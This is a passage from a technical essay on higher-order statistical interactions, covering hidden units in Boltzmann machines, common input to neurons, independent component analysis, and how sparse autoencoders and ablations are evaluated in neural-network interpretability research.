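The formulas allow strong higher-order interactions but don't show how common they are. di Sarra and Roudi (2026), in *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, calculated their typical size for random Gaussian weights. With step and ReLU hidden units, interactions became weaker as the order increased across almost the whole range they examined. With exponential units, each additional order multiplies the average interaction by

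e^(w₀ + σ²/2) − 1

where w₀ is the mean weight and σ² its variance. This factor exceeds 1 once w₀ + σ²/2 is greater than ln 2, or about 0.69. Beyond that point, higher orders are stronger on average.

Bulso and Roudi trained machines on handwritten digits, with 784 on-off pixels as visible units and between 50 and 1,200 hidden units. They compared interactions up to order three in the machines with 400 and 1,200 hidden units. In nearly all of these machines, the typical interaction size fell to about 3.5% of its previous value with each additional order. They describe the trained machines as essentially low-order models.

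This conclusion needs some caution, because 784 pixels form about 307,000 pairs but 80 million triplets. If a typical triplet coefficient is 0.035 times the size of a typical pair coefficient, the squared triplet coefficients still add up to roughly a third of the total for pairs. Small coefficients can therefore matter collectively, although this sum isn't a measure in bits. With up to about 400 hidden units, linear machines gave the best likelihoods on test images, but they stopped improving after about 100. With more than 400, exponential machines did best, so structure beyond pairs did improve the description of the digits.

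A machine can also fail to learn an interaction that it can represent. Di Sarra and Roudi trained machines with three visible and four hidden units on a target whose only interaction was a triplet term with a coefficient of about 1. With every activation function, the machine learned nearly independent units. It missed almost all the dependence in the target, even though its divergence from the target was only about 2% of the target's entropy. For a coefficient of exactly 1, the target's entire multi-information is only 1.9% of its entropy.

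They attribute the failure to suitable weights being rare compared with the many that give low-order models. The weights also started close to zero, where a triplet contribution is a product of three small numbers, so longer training might have helped. An exponential machine with eight hidden units and larger initial weights better recovered a target with strong higher-order interactions, while step and ReLU machines again learned low-order models instead. The absence of triplet terms in a trained machine is therefore weak evidence that the data have none.

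### Replacing interactions with hidden units

The calculation also works in reverse: given any interactions among binary units, one can find hidden units that reproduce them through pairwise couplings alone. For a triplet interaction of strength J, it takes one hidden unit with a bias of −30, weights of 20 to units 1 and 2, and a weight of J to unit 3. If J is moderate, the hidden unit contributes almost nothing to the log-probability unless units 1 and 2 are both active. When they are, it contributes about 10 + Jx₃. Its total contribution is therefore approximately

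x₁x₂(10 + Jx₃) = 10x₁x₂ + Jx₁x₂x₃

A direct coupling of −10 between units 1 and 2 cancels the unwanted pair term and leaves only the triplet term. Larger weights make the approximation as accurate as required.

Montúfar and Rauh (2016), in *Hierarchical Models as Marginals of Hierarchical Models*, cite an earlier proof by Younes that a model with M higher-order interactions needs at most M hidden units of this kind. They reduce the number by using each hidden unit to produce several interactions. In the example above, weights from the same hidden unit to units 4 and 5 would create separate interactions for the groups 1-2-4 and 1-2-5. Ten units form 120 triplets, and 20 hidden units are enough to control the interactions of all of them.

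The next table shows how many hidden units are enough to represent interactions of every order if the visible units can also have direct pairwise couplings.

| Visible units | Possible interactions of order three and above | Hidden units that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 |
| 10 | 968 | 219 |
| 20 | 1,048,365 | 272,141 |

The reduction is substantial, but the number of hidden units still grows almost as fast as the number of states. The result guarantees that a pairwise description with hidden units exists, but not that it is short. It can be short only if the data have simple causes, as in the worked example.

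### Many explanations for the same data

The same flexibility makes hidden variables hard to identify. In the worked example, one model has a hidden cause and no direct interactions, while another has three single-unit terms, three pair interactions and a triplet interaction. Both have seven parameters and fit the distribution exactly, so fit and parameter count give no reason to prefer either model.

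*Linear* hidden units have a further ambiguity. Suppose visible units 1 and 2 each have weights of 1 to hidden units A and B, while unit 3 has weights of 1 and −1. The coupling between two visible units is the sum of the products of their weights, which gives 2 for units 1 and 2 and 0 for the other pairs. The couplings are the same if units 1 and 2 instead have a weight of √2 to A only, and unit 3 has a weight of √2 to B only. The distribution is also the same if the hidden units have zero mean at rest. Yet unit 3 shares both hidden variables with units 1 and 2 in the first version and neither in the second.

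Bulso and Roudi point out that higher-order interactions remove this freedom. With nonlinear hidden units, the same weights determine the interactions at every order, so two sets of weights that produce the same pairwise interactions will generally produce different triplet interactions. Higher-order structure makes a pairwise model less accurate, but it can help an analyst identify hidden variables.

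Some distributions rule out simple hidden causes. If exactly one of three units is active on every input, a single on-off cause cannot explain the distribution when the units are independent given that cause. Any of the three units can be the active one, but the cause is only ever on or off, so at least two of the units must each be active some of the time under the same setting of the cause. Because they are independent under that setting, they would sometimes be active together, which the rule forbids. Montúfar and Rauh show that two hidden units are enough to produce this distribution. It is the three-unit version of the days-of-the-week example in the first section, so a purely pairwise distribution can still need more than one on-off cause.

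Ecologists face the same difficulty when they ask whether species affect each other only in pairs. *Is higher-order physics different?* (2026) notes that apparent group effects arise automatically if a model omits the resources species compete for. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because effective pairwise models can reproduce population records generated by higher-order rules. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) concludes that higher-order dependence alone can't establish a higher-order mechanism. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure the suspected hidden variable, intervene to block its influence, or record finely enough in time to distinguish simultaneous effects from successive ones.

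### Common input to nerve cells

In a recording of nerve cells, an obvious hidden variable is input that many cells receive at once. *An analytically tractable model of neural population activity* (Macke, Opper and Bethge, 2010) studies this shared input with the thresholded Gaussian model from the second section. Each cell adds a shared Gaussian input to its own Gaussian noise and is active if the total exceeds a threshold. Given the shared input, the cells are independent.

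Gaussian hidden units in a restricted Boltzmann machine produce only pairwise interactions because the log-odds that a visible unit is active are a linear function of the hidden value. In the common-input model, the log-odds are a nonlinear function of the shared input, which is enough to create higher-order interactions.

Macke and colleagues show analytically that a small change in pair correlations can cause a large change in higher-order ones. The higher-order correlations strongly affect the activity's entropy, sparsity, and heat capacity, a quantity from physics that measures how widely the log-probability varies between states. Macke and colleagues suggest that common input could explain some surprising effects in neural recordings, so these effects alone aren't evidence of special wiring between the recorded cells.

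*Simultaneous silence organizes structured higher-order interactions in neural populations* reports that in the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, the signs of interactions alternate from one order to the next. Thresholded units with correlated Gaussian inputs showed the same alternation. In the formulas for these interactions, the probability that all units are silent is in the numerator for pairs, the denominator for triplets and the numerator again for groups of four. Excess silence therefore pushes the interactions up, down and up again, which may explain the alternation.

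The effect doesn't depend on the crude model of a nerve cell as a simple threshold. Leen and Shea-Brown (2015), in *A Simple Mechanism for Beyond-Pairwise Correlations in Integrate-and-Fire Neurons*, simulated cells that accumulate input until they spike. Shared fluctuating input again produced strong correlations that a pairwise model couldn't capture. Barreiro and colleagues found that higher-order correlations in small circuits with shared input stayed far below their statistical maximum. Shared input is therefore enough to create higher-order structure, but the amount depends on the circuit.

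### Hidden units fitted to 1,560 mouse neurons

Restricted Boltzmann machines can also model much larger recordings than the direct pairwise fits described earlier can. In *Uncovering statistical structure in large-scale neural activity with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Béreux, Catania and colleagues (2026) used public recordings of roughly 1,500 to 2,000 neurons in mice performing a visual task. They marked each neuron as active or silent in each 20-millisecond bin, and kept only every fifth bin because neighbouring bins were largely redundant.

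Their main example has 1,560 neurons and 128 on-off hidden units. Machines with 256 or 512 hidden units eventually overfitted, so they chose the largest size that did not. The machine has about 200,000 weights, whereas a full pairwise model would have 1.2 million couplings.

They tested it by drawing 10,000 synthetic states and comparing them with the training data. The synthetic states matched the activity of single neurons, the covariances and the third cumulants about as well as held-out data did. The synthetic states also matched the distribution of the number of neurons active at once, which the pairwise model of the 40 retinal cells failed to match.

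Béreux and colleagues then summed out the hidden units and calculated the effective pair and triplet interactions. Most were close to zero, and a few were much stronger. They also measured how much the effective coupling between two neurons varied with the state of all the others. Such variation is a sign of higher-order interactions. Some brain regions showed much more of it than others, but these regions differed from mouse to mouse. They can't tell whether the pattern reflects the regions themselves or how densely the electrodes sampled them.

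The tests compare the machine with the recordings but not with a fitted pairwise model. Pair couplings alone might also match the third cumulants well, so the machine's good match doesn't establish that triplet interactions are needed to describe the neurons' activity. The extracted triplet terms aren't conclusive either, because on-off hidden units generally produce interactions of all orders, even when the machine only approximates pairwise data. Repeating the analysis on samples from a pairwise model, the control described earlier, would show how large these terms become when the data contain no triplet interactions.

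### The class label as a hidden variable

Class labels have the same effect on continuous activations. Suppose the inputs come from two classes, and the activations in each are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix but different means. If a fraction q of inputs belong to class 1, the log-probability of the pooled activations is

ln P(x) = (log-density of the class 0 Gaussian) + ln(1 + e^(w·x + c)) + constant

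The vector w is the difference between the two means multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix, and c depends on q and the means. The first term contains only single-unit and pair terms. The second has the same form as an on-off hidden unit's contribution to a restricted Boltzmann machine, so the label is mathematically equivalent to one more hidden unit.

The cumulants are easy to calculate because each activation is a class mean plus Gaussian variation that is independent of the class. Cumulants of independent parts add, and the Gaussian part has none above order two. If class 1 raises the mean of each of three units by d, their third cumulant over the pooled inputs is

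q(1 − q)(1 − 2q)d³

For q = 0.1 and d = 2, the third cumulant is 0.58 in the pooled data and zero within either class. If the two classes are equally common, the third cumulant is zero even in the pooled data, but the fourth cumulant of four units raised in the same way is −d⁴/8, so an analyst who checked only triplets would miss the interaction.

Classes can also differ in their covariances, as in the earlier example with a covariance of +0.8 in one class and −0.8 in the other. If both classes are Gaussian and equally common, the pooled covariance of the two units is zero, but the fourth cumulant in which each unit appears twice is 1.28. This cumulant is zero within each class. Adding the label to the model as another unit does not make the model pairwise, however, because the coupling between the two units depends on the label, which requires a third-order interaction term containing the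 label and both units.

Dividing the inputs into enough classes can account for any structure, because in the extreme case each class contains a single state and has no dependence left. An explanation based on classes is therefore more convincing when the labels come from outside the analysis, as with handwritten digits, than when the analyst chose the classes to fit the activations. If the classes were found in the activations, the mixture should at least predict held-out inputs better than a single Gaussian does.

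## How the choice of units changes the order of interaction

In the parity example from the first section, replacing the third unit with the product of all three removed every interaction. The joint entropy stayed at 2 bits, but the sum of the separate entropies fell from 3 bits to 2, so the multi-information fell from 1 bit to 0. The order of an interaction therefore depends on both the distribution and the choice of units.

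If any function of the activations can be a unit, every continuous distribution can be described without interactions. One way is to replace the first activation with its rank among all inputs, the second with its rank among inputs that have the same first activation, the third with its rank among inputs that share the first two, and so on. The new units are always independent, but they explain nothing, because their definitions now contain all the complexity. The order of interaction is therefore meaningful only if we restrict what counts as a unit. Interpretability researchers usually restrict units to directions, which are weighted sums of neurons.

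### Why covariance can't choose the directions

Activations are uncorrelated along many different sets of directions, so a lack of correlation is not enough to pick out one set. Whitening is a linear transformation that turns activations with any invertible covariance matrix into units z with zero mean, unit variance and no correlations. If R is a rotation, the covariance matrix of Rz is RIRᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix, so the rotated units are also white. For Gaussian activations, no other statistic can distinguish z from Rz, because the density of a white Gaussian depends only on the squared distance from the origin, z₁² + z₂² + …, which is the same after every rotation.

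Principal component analysis (PCA) returns perpendicular directions ordered by variance. But features don't have to be perpendicular, and when two features have equal variance, PCA doesn't determine unique components in their plane.

Non-Gaussian activations can reveal more. Suppose two independent sources are each zero on 90% of inputs and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability. We measure them along two perpendicular axes that may be rotated away from the sources. The variance along each axis is 0.1 at every angle, but the excess kurtosis changes:

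| Angle between the axes and the sources | Correlation between the two units | Excess kurtosis of each unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 7 |
| 22.5° | 0 | 5.25 |
| 45° | 0 | 3.5 |

Rotation mixes the sources, and mixing makes each unit more Gaussian. At 45 degrees the units are u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. When exactly one source is active, which happens on 18% of inputs, u and v have the same nonzero magnitude. The mutual information between u and v is 0.68 bits, even though they are uncorrelated.

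Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this effect to find the sources. It whitens the data and then chooses the rotation that minimises the multi-information, as Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) explain in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*. Rotation leaves the joint entropy unchanged, so this also minimises the sum of the units' separate entropies. A Gaussian has the largest entropy of any distribution with the same variance, so ICA makes the units as non-Gaussian as possible.

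Suppose the activations are x = As, where the sources in s are independent and the matrix A is invertible. By the central theorem of ICA, if at most one source is Gaussian, the sources are the only independent units, up to order, sign and scale. If two sources are Gaussian, whitening makes their joint distribution rotationally symmetric, so every rotation of their plane gives another independent pair. A single Gaussian source can still be identified, because the other sources leave only one direction for it.

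### What else can pick out a direction

The rotation argument applies to a single covariance matrix, so additional covariances can sometimes identify the true axes. Suppose two independent Gaussian sources have unit variance and correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 with their own values at the previous token. Two units along axes rotated 45 degrees from the sources are uncorrelated at any one token, but each has a covariance of 0.4 with the other's previous value. Only the true axes remove this covariance. Covariances between tokens can therefore separate Gaussian sources, which ordinary ICA can't do.

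Covariances from separate classes can do the same. In an earlier example, two inputs had a covariance of +0.8 in one class and −0.8 in the other. If the classes are equally common, the pooled covariance matrix has no preferred directions, but the sum and the difference of the inputs are the only pair of linear combinations, up to scaling, that are uncorrelated within both classes.

The network also processes some directions differently from others. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so if its inputs follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution centred on zero, each neuron outputs zero on half of the inputs, while the sum of two neurons' outputs is zero on only a quarter. This makes neurons natural units inside a layer, whereas the residual stream has no nonlinearity that acts on each entry separately. The weights of later layers show which directions those layers use, and gradients and interventions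 show which directions affect the output. To first order, setting a unit's activation to zero changes the output by minus the product of the activation and the output's gradient with respect to it. The average of that product includes the covariance between activation and gradient, which activation statistics alone do not include.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions, and what it finds without any

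An SAE reconstructs each activation vector as a weighted sum of latent directions. Training either penalises the size of the latent activations or limits how many latents can be active. In the two-source example, the absolute values of the two units along the true axes sum to 0.20 on average, and an average of 0.20 units are nonzero. At 45 degrees, these averages rise to 0.27 and 0.37. The covariances are identical, so the smaller values and fewer nonzero units along the true axes are due to higher-order structure. Unlike ICA, an SAE can learn far more directions than the activations have dimensions.

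*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) gives a theorem that assumes each activation is a combination of at most k directions from a fixed dictionary, plus bounded noise. Under some further conditions and with unlimited data, any local optimum of SAE training recovers the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its directions.

An SAE also returns latents when no such dictionary exists. Suppose the activations form a round Gaussian cloud in a plane. Eight latents point in evenly spaced directions, and only the nearest one is active on each input. These latents explain 95% of the variance, and each is active on one input in eight. Rotating all eight by 10 degrees would explain just as much variance, so none of their directions is special in the data.

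The example also shows that an SAE can create dependence. The cloud's two units are independent, so they have no interaction of any order. The eight latents follow a rule that exactly one is active, and their on-off states have 1.35 bits of multi-information. An analyst who studied only the latents would find strong structure that came entirely from the dictionary.

### Random transformers and random dictionaries

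In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 latents per SAE, then tested how well the descriptions identified the tokens that activated the latents. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control that gave each occurrence of a token a fresh random embedding, the scores were close to chance.

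A random transformer lacks what training adds, but its activations still have structure. Its embedding table contains Gaussian random numbers, but each token always gets the same row. The embeddings can therefore take only one value per token in the vocabulary, and some values are far more common than others. This distribution is very non-Gaussian, and latents that respond to single tokens fit it well. The control destroyed this regularity. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that SAEs explained about the same fraction of variance in an untrained Pythia-70m as in the trained one, and attributed this to regularities in the text.

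Heap and colleagues found that latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in trained models than in random ones, where they mostly stayed tied to one or a few. They stress that SAEs may well capture learned features that the average scores don't reflect. Earlier work on one-layer transformers and on chess games had found clear differences between trained and random networks, and the gap in scores was also larger in the smallest Pythia model.

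A separate toy experiment compared SAEs on two data sets. One combined 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, and the other was Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation. For the same explained variance, the SAE's code was much sparser on the first data set, so SAEs respond to non-Gaussian structure. The difference was much smaller after both data sets had passed through a random two-layer network.

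A Gaussian that also matches the covariances would be a stricter control, because covariance alone can make an SAE look good. In a vision model studied in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one principal component held 96% of the variance. An SAE could explain that share of a matched Gaussian's variance by representing a single direction. The actual SAE left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but this was 34% of the variance outside that component.

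*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) first tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and about 20 were active at a time, independently of each other. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. One matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to identify the directions, and the failures must come from how the other designs learn.

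When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

Korznikov and colleagues then tested SAEs on real activations, mainly from the language model Gemma 2 2B, with some of their parts fixed at random values. The decoder contains the directions used to rebuild the activation, and the encoder determines when each latent is active. In one version, they drew the random directions from a Gaussian with the activations' covariance, so the starting dictionary reflected only pairwise statistics.

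| What training could change | Variance explained | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| everything | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| everything, but decoder directions had to stay near their random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| everything except the decoder directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| everything except the encoder directions | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without changing its other attributes. The scores come from two SAE designs and several sparsity levels, so small differences mean little.

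The second row is less random than it sounds, because "near" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can move within that limit to a similarity of 0.6 with the feature, whereas unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions rarely have a similarity above 0.1. The strongest-looking baseline may therefore have learned a good deal. With a completely fixed decoder, the variance explained and the editing score are considerably lower. The accuracy of detecting concepts such as sentiment from a single latent is 0.70 whether or not the decoder is trained, so it can't be used to validate a dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not as a verdict on SAEs.

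*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) found that learned latents did better than random ones at matching corresponding symbols between collections, such as two knowledge graphs or libraries of formal mathematics. The random dictionary had the same width as the SAE (131,072 entries) and averaged almost as many active entries (123 compared with 128), but it did clearly worse on the mathematics. Whitening, which uses only covariances, also did clearly worse on the mathematics, but it tied with or beat the SAE on the two knowledge-graph tasks, scoring 0.99 and 0.96 out of 1. The advantage of learned latents therefore depends on the task. The random dictionary was also an imperfect control, because half of the time it had 50 or fewer active entries.

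In a different reply, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) accept many of the negative results. They argue that SAEs do badly mainly when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, and are better at suggesting concepts nobody specified in advance. This could justify using SAEs to generate hypotheses even if individual latents aren't the network's real units. It doesn't answer the random-transformer result, because the latents in that experiment also had plausible descriptions.

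### Do the same latents come back?

The rotated dictionaries for the Gaussian cloud suggest a test. If the data don't determine the directions, SAEs with different random starting weights should find different ones. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly defines an SAE as identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the entries.

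Current SAEs often fail this test. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared two SAEs with 32,000 latents each, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160m. After matching, some latents had a close counterpart in the other SAE, while "orphan" latents had none. In the vision model with the dominant component, only 29% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

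An orphan may still be meaningful, since the synthetic results show that training can miss features that the data identify, and two runs could miss different ones. Recurrence doesn't guarantee that a latent is meaningful either, since any SAE will find a direction that holds most of the variance. But strong dependence among orphans is poor evidence about the network, because another training run might replace both the latents and their dependence.

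### What remains after the change of units

ICA minimises dependence, but it can't remove all of it unless the activations are a linear mixture of independent sources. Oyama and colleagues measured the remaining dependence in 300-dimensional word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector. This is a simpler case than a language model's activations because the inputs are words in a vocabulary.

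The components S₁, S₂, … are uncorrelated, with zero mean and unit variance. If Sᵢ and Sⱼ are also independent, then E(Sᵢ²Sⱼ²), the average product of their squares, is 1. A higher value means that words with extreme values on one component tend to have extreme values on the other. The reported values include 2.32 for a DNA component and an acids component, 1.93 for a cooked dishes component and a beer component, and 0.99 for the dishes component and one for statesmen and philosophers.

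They then asked the language model GPT-4o mini which of two components was closer in meaning to a third. It chose the component most strongly dependent on the third in 69% of cases and a weakly dependent one in 27%. When the fifth-strongest component replaced the strongest, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%. The remaining dependence therefore has some relation to meaning. A general tendency for some words to have larger vectors can't explain this relation, because it would also raise the dependence between unrelated pairs.

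For such components, E(Sᵢ²Sⱼ²) − 1 is a fourth cumulant of only two components, so the result shows structure beyond covariance but not an interaction among three or more.

SAE latents also remain statistically dependent. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) recorded which of about 16,000 latents in Gemma 2 2B were active in the same block of 256 tokens, across 50,000 documents. They measured the dependence of each pair with the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two on-off variables, and grouped latents that tended to be active together. One group responded mainly to code and mathematics, and another to English prose.

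Latents in the same group also tended to point in similar directions. Two measures of this agreement were 954 and 74 standard deviations above chance. These figures rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how strong the agreement is, because the values expected by chance vary very little across 16,000 latents. The groups are built from pairs, and a hidden variable, the topic of a document, could explain most of them. The groups are good evidence that latents aren't independent, but not that each group should replace its members as a unit.

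### A group, or a poor dictionary?

Dependence between two latents could mean that they point in the wrong directions or that the feature itself needs more than one dimension. To tell these apart, we can rotate the axes within the plane that contains the two directions. Let u and v be white units along two perpendicular axes in that plane:

| What the plane contains | E(u²v²) before rotation | E(u²v²) at the best angle | Natural unit |
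|---|---|---|---|
| a round Gaussian cloud | 1 | 1 | the plane, with no preferred axes |
| the two sparse sources, with axes at 45° | 4.5 | 1 | the two source directions |
| a circle, present on every input | 0.5 | 0.5 | the plane |
| a circle, present on 10% of inputs | 5 | 5 | the plane |

A circular feature might represent the day of the week or the hue of a colour. Every point on the circle is equally likely when the feature is present, and the activation is at the centre when it is absent. The sparse sources and the circle start with nearly the same dependence (second and fourth rows). A better choice of directions removes it for the sparse sources, but no rotation changes it for the circle. Describing the circular feature with two separate directions would miss that it varies by position on the circle.

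This difference can be invisible in the on-off states of latents. Eight latents arranged around a circle have the same on-off pattern as the eight that divided up the Gaussian cloud. Bhalla and colleagues found groups of latents that cover different parts of a concept's range, which could in principle come from either a ring or a cloud. An analyst would need to look at the activations in the subspace itself to tell which.

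Groups can also form because a variable has many mutually exclusive values. Suppose a sentence has one of 77 equally likely subjects, and each subject has its own latent. Exactly one of the 77 latents is then active. Their on-off states have 1.4 bits of multi-information, which disappears if we treat "subject" as a single unit with 77 values.

Dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, go against the aim of sparsity, and many researchers suspected they were artifacts of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on the rest, which had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. Longer training didn't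 reduce the number of dense latents.

Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens had a partner pointing in nearly the opposite direction. SAE latents can't be negative, so representing both ends of one line takes two of them. Suppose two such latents are each active on 40% of tokens and never together. Their on-off states have 0.42 bits of mutual information. This dependence comes from splitting one genuine direction into two latents, and it vanishes if we merge them into a single unit that can be positive or negative.

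The removal experiment shows that the subspace is a property of the activations, but a dense Gaussian component would give the same result. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* mentions that such a component might also explain part of the error that remains however wide the SAE is. If the subspace comes from such a component, the rotation argument would apply inside it, and activation statistics could identify the subspace but not the directions in it.

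Examining the network's weights and intervening on its activations provides the missing evidence for some dense latents. Sun and colleagues looked for latents aligned with the ten directions that have the least direct effect on the model's next-token scores. Only about 0.4% of latents in one late layer qualified, but they made up 40% of the dense ones. Removing one of these directions changed how uncertain the model's predictions were, and the effect shrank when the researchers froze the scaling step that normalises the activations. This shows that the direction has a role in the computation, which its activity rate alone couldn't establish. Other latents in the same subspace had negligible effects.

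Another class of dense latents seemed to mean different things in different texts. In one text, an opposed pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent of such a pair, then asked a language model which of the two latents had examples that resembled the continuation. For the pairs with the clearest effects, the answer was "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. If this reading is right, a latent's direction has no fixed meaning, and the natural unit is the direction together with whatever sets its meaning in a given text.

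### Should the best units be those with the simplest interactions?

The main argument for choosing units that depend little on each other is that they give a shorter description. If we encode each unit separately, the average code length is the sum of their entropies, which exceeds the joint entropy by the multi-information. The two sparse sources take 1.14 bits per input when encoded along their own axes and 1.82 bits along axes rotated by 45 degrees. Units with little dependence are also easier to study, because what we learn about one still holds when the others change.

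A fair comparison of units also has to count the length of their definitions. This rules out the ranking recipe from the start of the section, whose definitions can be as complicated as the data. It also affects how finely to divide features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives the example of a language with a very small vocabulary, where the single word "sidewalktree" might save space in both the dictionary and the descriptions. If sidewalks and trees appear only together, on 10% of inputs, encoding them as one unit takes 0.47 bits per input, while encoding them separately takes 0.94. The combined word becomes less useful once trees also appear alone. The best units can therefore change with the inputs even when the network stays the same.

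The paper proves that a dictionary with fewer elements than there are true features can still approximately recover some of those features, if the data are well behaved. It extends the result, with an adjustment, to hierarchical features, where a broad "parent" feature is active whenever a narrower "child" feature is.

Description length can also favour structured units. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that networks combine fillers, such as words, with roles, such as subject or object. Each combination is the tensor product of a filler vector and a role vector, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. The activation is a linear function of the sum of these products. This lets a network distinguish "the actor will see the chef" from "the chef will see the actor", even though both contain the same words.

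They fitted this model to sentences with 77 occupations as subjects and objects and 5 verbs. It explained more than 90% of the variance in models built to represent sentences, and more than 60% in language models. But a dictionary with one unrestricted direction for each of the 159 word-role combinations includes their model as a special case and would fit the training data at least as well, so a good fit is no reason to prefer the product structure. The stronger argument for it is that it needs fewer vectors. For 10,000 words and 10 roles, the dictionary would need 100,000 separate directions, while the product structure would need 10,010 vectors and one shared matrix. Because the sentences all had the same form, the experiment doesn't show how well the approach works on ordinary text.

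The criterion also has a serious weakness, because the units with the least dependence may not be the ones the network uses. As noted earlier, a sparser dictionary can make small groups of latents look more pairwise just by making them less active. Hierarchies cause a different problem. Suppose "animal" is present on 10% of inputs and "dog" on 2%, always together with "animal". Two dictionaries can represent this:

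| Latents | Average number active | Multi-information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| "animal" and "dog" | 0.12 | 0.069 |
| "animal other than a dog" and "dog, including what it shares with other animals" | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The second dictionary is sparser and its latents are almost independent, so it is better by both criteria. But its first latent doesn't activate on dogs, so someone who used it to detect animals would miss a fifth of them. If the two features always have the same strength when present, both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. The choice between them depends on whether later layers respond to dogs as animals, which we can't determine from the activation distribution.

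## Whether statistical interactions reveal how a network computes

Whether later layers respond to dogs as animals depends on the function the network computes, which determines what the network would do with any combination of activations, including ones that never occur. The activation distribution describes only which combinations occur and how often. Units can interact statistically without interacting in the function, and they can interact in the function without interacting statistically.

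Suppose an input bit is on half the time, and two units each copy it correctly on 90% of inputs, with independent errors. The units agree on 82% of inputs and have a correlation of 0.64, but neither affects the other, so forcing the first unit on doesn't change the second.

Suppose two independent units feed a third, which computes their AND. A model of the two units' activations contains no coupling between them. But their effects on the output interact, because switching the first unit on changes the output only when the second is on. If the third unit computes XOR instead, switching the first unit on turns the output on when the second is off and turns it off when the second is on.

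When the output is included as a third unit, XOR appears as a third-order interaction but AND does not, because AND's pair statistics determine the whole distribution. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* counts the affected unit when it assigns an order to a mechanism, so a joint influence of two units on a third has order three. By this count, AND is a third-order mechanism that produces a pairwise distribution. Conversely, the hidden cause described earlier influenced each unit separately but produced a triplet interaction among them. *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (2022) draws this distinction between mechanisms and behaviour in general terms and stresses that high-order behaviour doesn't require high-order mechanisms.

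When a group mechanism does affect the statistics, the size of the effect is a poor measure of the mechanism's strength. *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024) analyses systems in which group mechanisms produce synergy that does not appear in low-order statistics. The amount of synergy in these systems depends non-linearly on the balance between low-order and higher-order mechanisms.

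The choice of inputs can also create dependence. If an analyst keeps only the inputs on which the AND is off, the two independent units are never on together. Studying only the prompts on which a language model gives a particular answer could create interactions in the same way.

Strong dependence between units can also hide which function the network computes from them. If two units always agree, their AND, their OR and a copy of the first unit all give the same output on every input. To tell these functions apart, we have to intervene and make the units disagree.

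### What removing units together shows

An ablation removes a unit's contribution by fixing its activation at a baseline value, such as zero. Let E(A) be the drop in the network's output when we remove unit A, and E(AB) the drop when we remove A and B together. The ablation interaction of the two units is

E(AB) − E(A) − E(B)

The table shows its value when both units start at 1 and removal sets them to 0.

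| Output | E(A) | E(B) | E(AB) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| A OR B | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

When two units are combined by OR, either can produce the output alone. This redundancy makes ablation effects superadditive, meaning that removing both units does more damage than the sum of the single removals. When they are combined by AND, the output requires both units, so the first removal does all the damage and the effects are subadditive. Effects are also subadditive when the units form a chain in which A affects the output only through B.

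The signs reverse if we start with both units off and measure the gain from restoring them, because restoring one unit recovers none of the output with AND and all of it with OR. The labels "synergistic" and "redundant" are therefore ambiguous for ablation results unless we also state the starting point.

For three units, the single and pair removals predict a joint effect of

E(AB) + E(AC) + E(BC) − E(A) − E(B) − E(C)

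The three-way interaction is the measured E(ABC) minus this prediction. Its formula adds and subtracts the network's output over the eight combinations of three units. The formula for θ₁₂₃ has the same form but uses the log-probability instead, so neither result determines the other.

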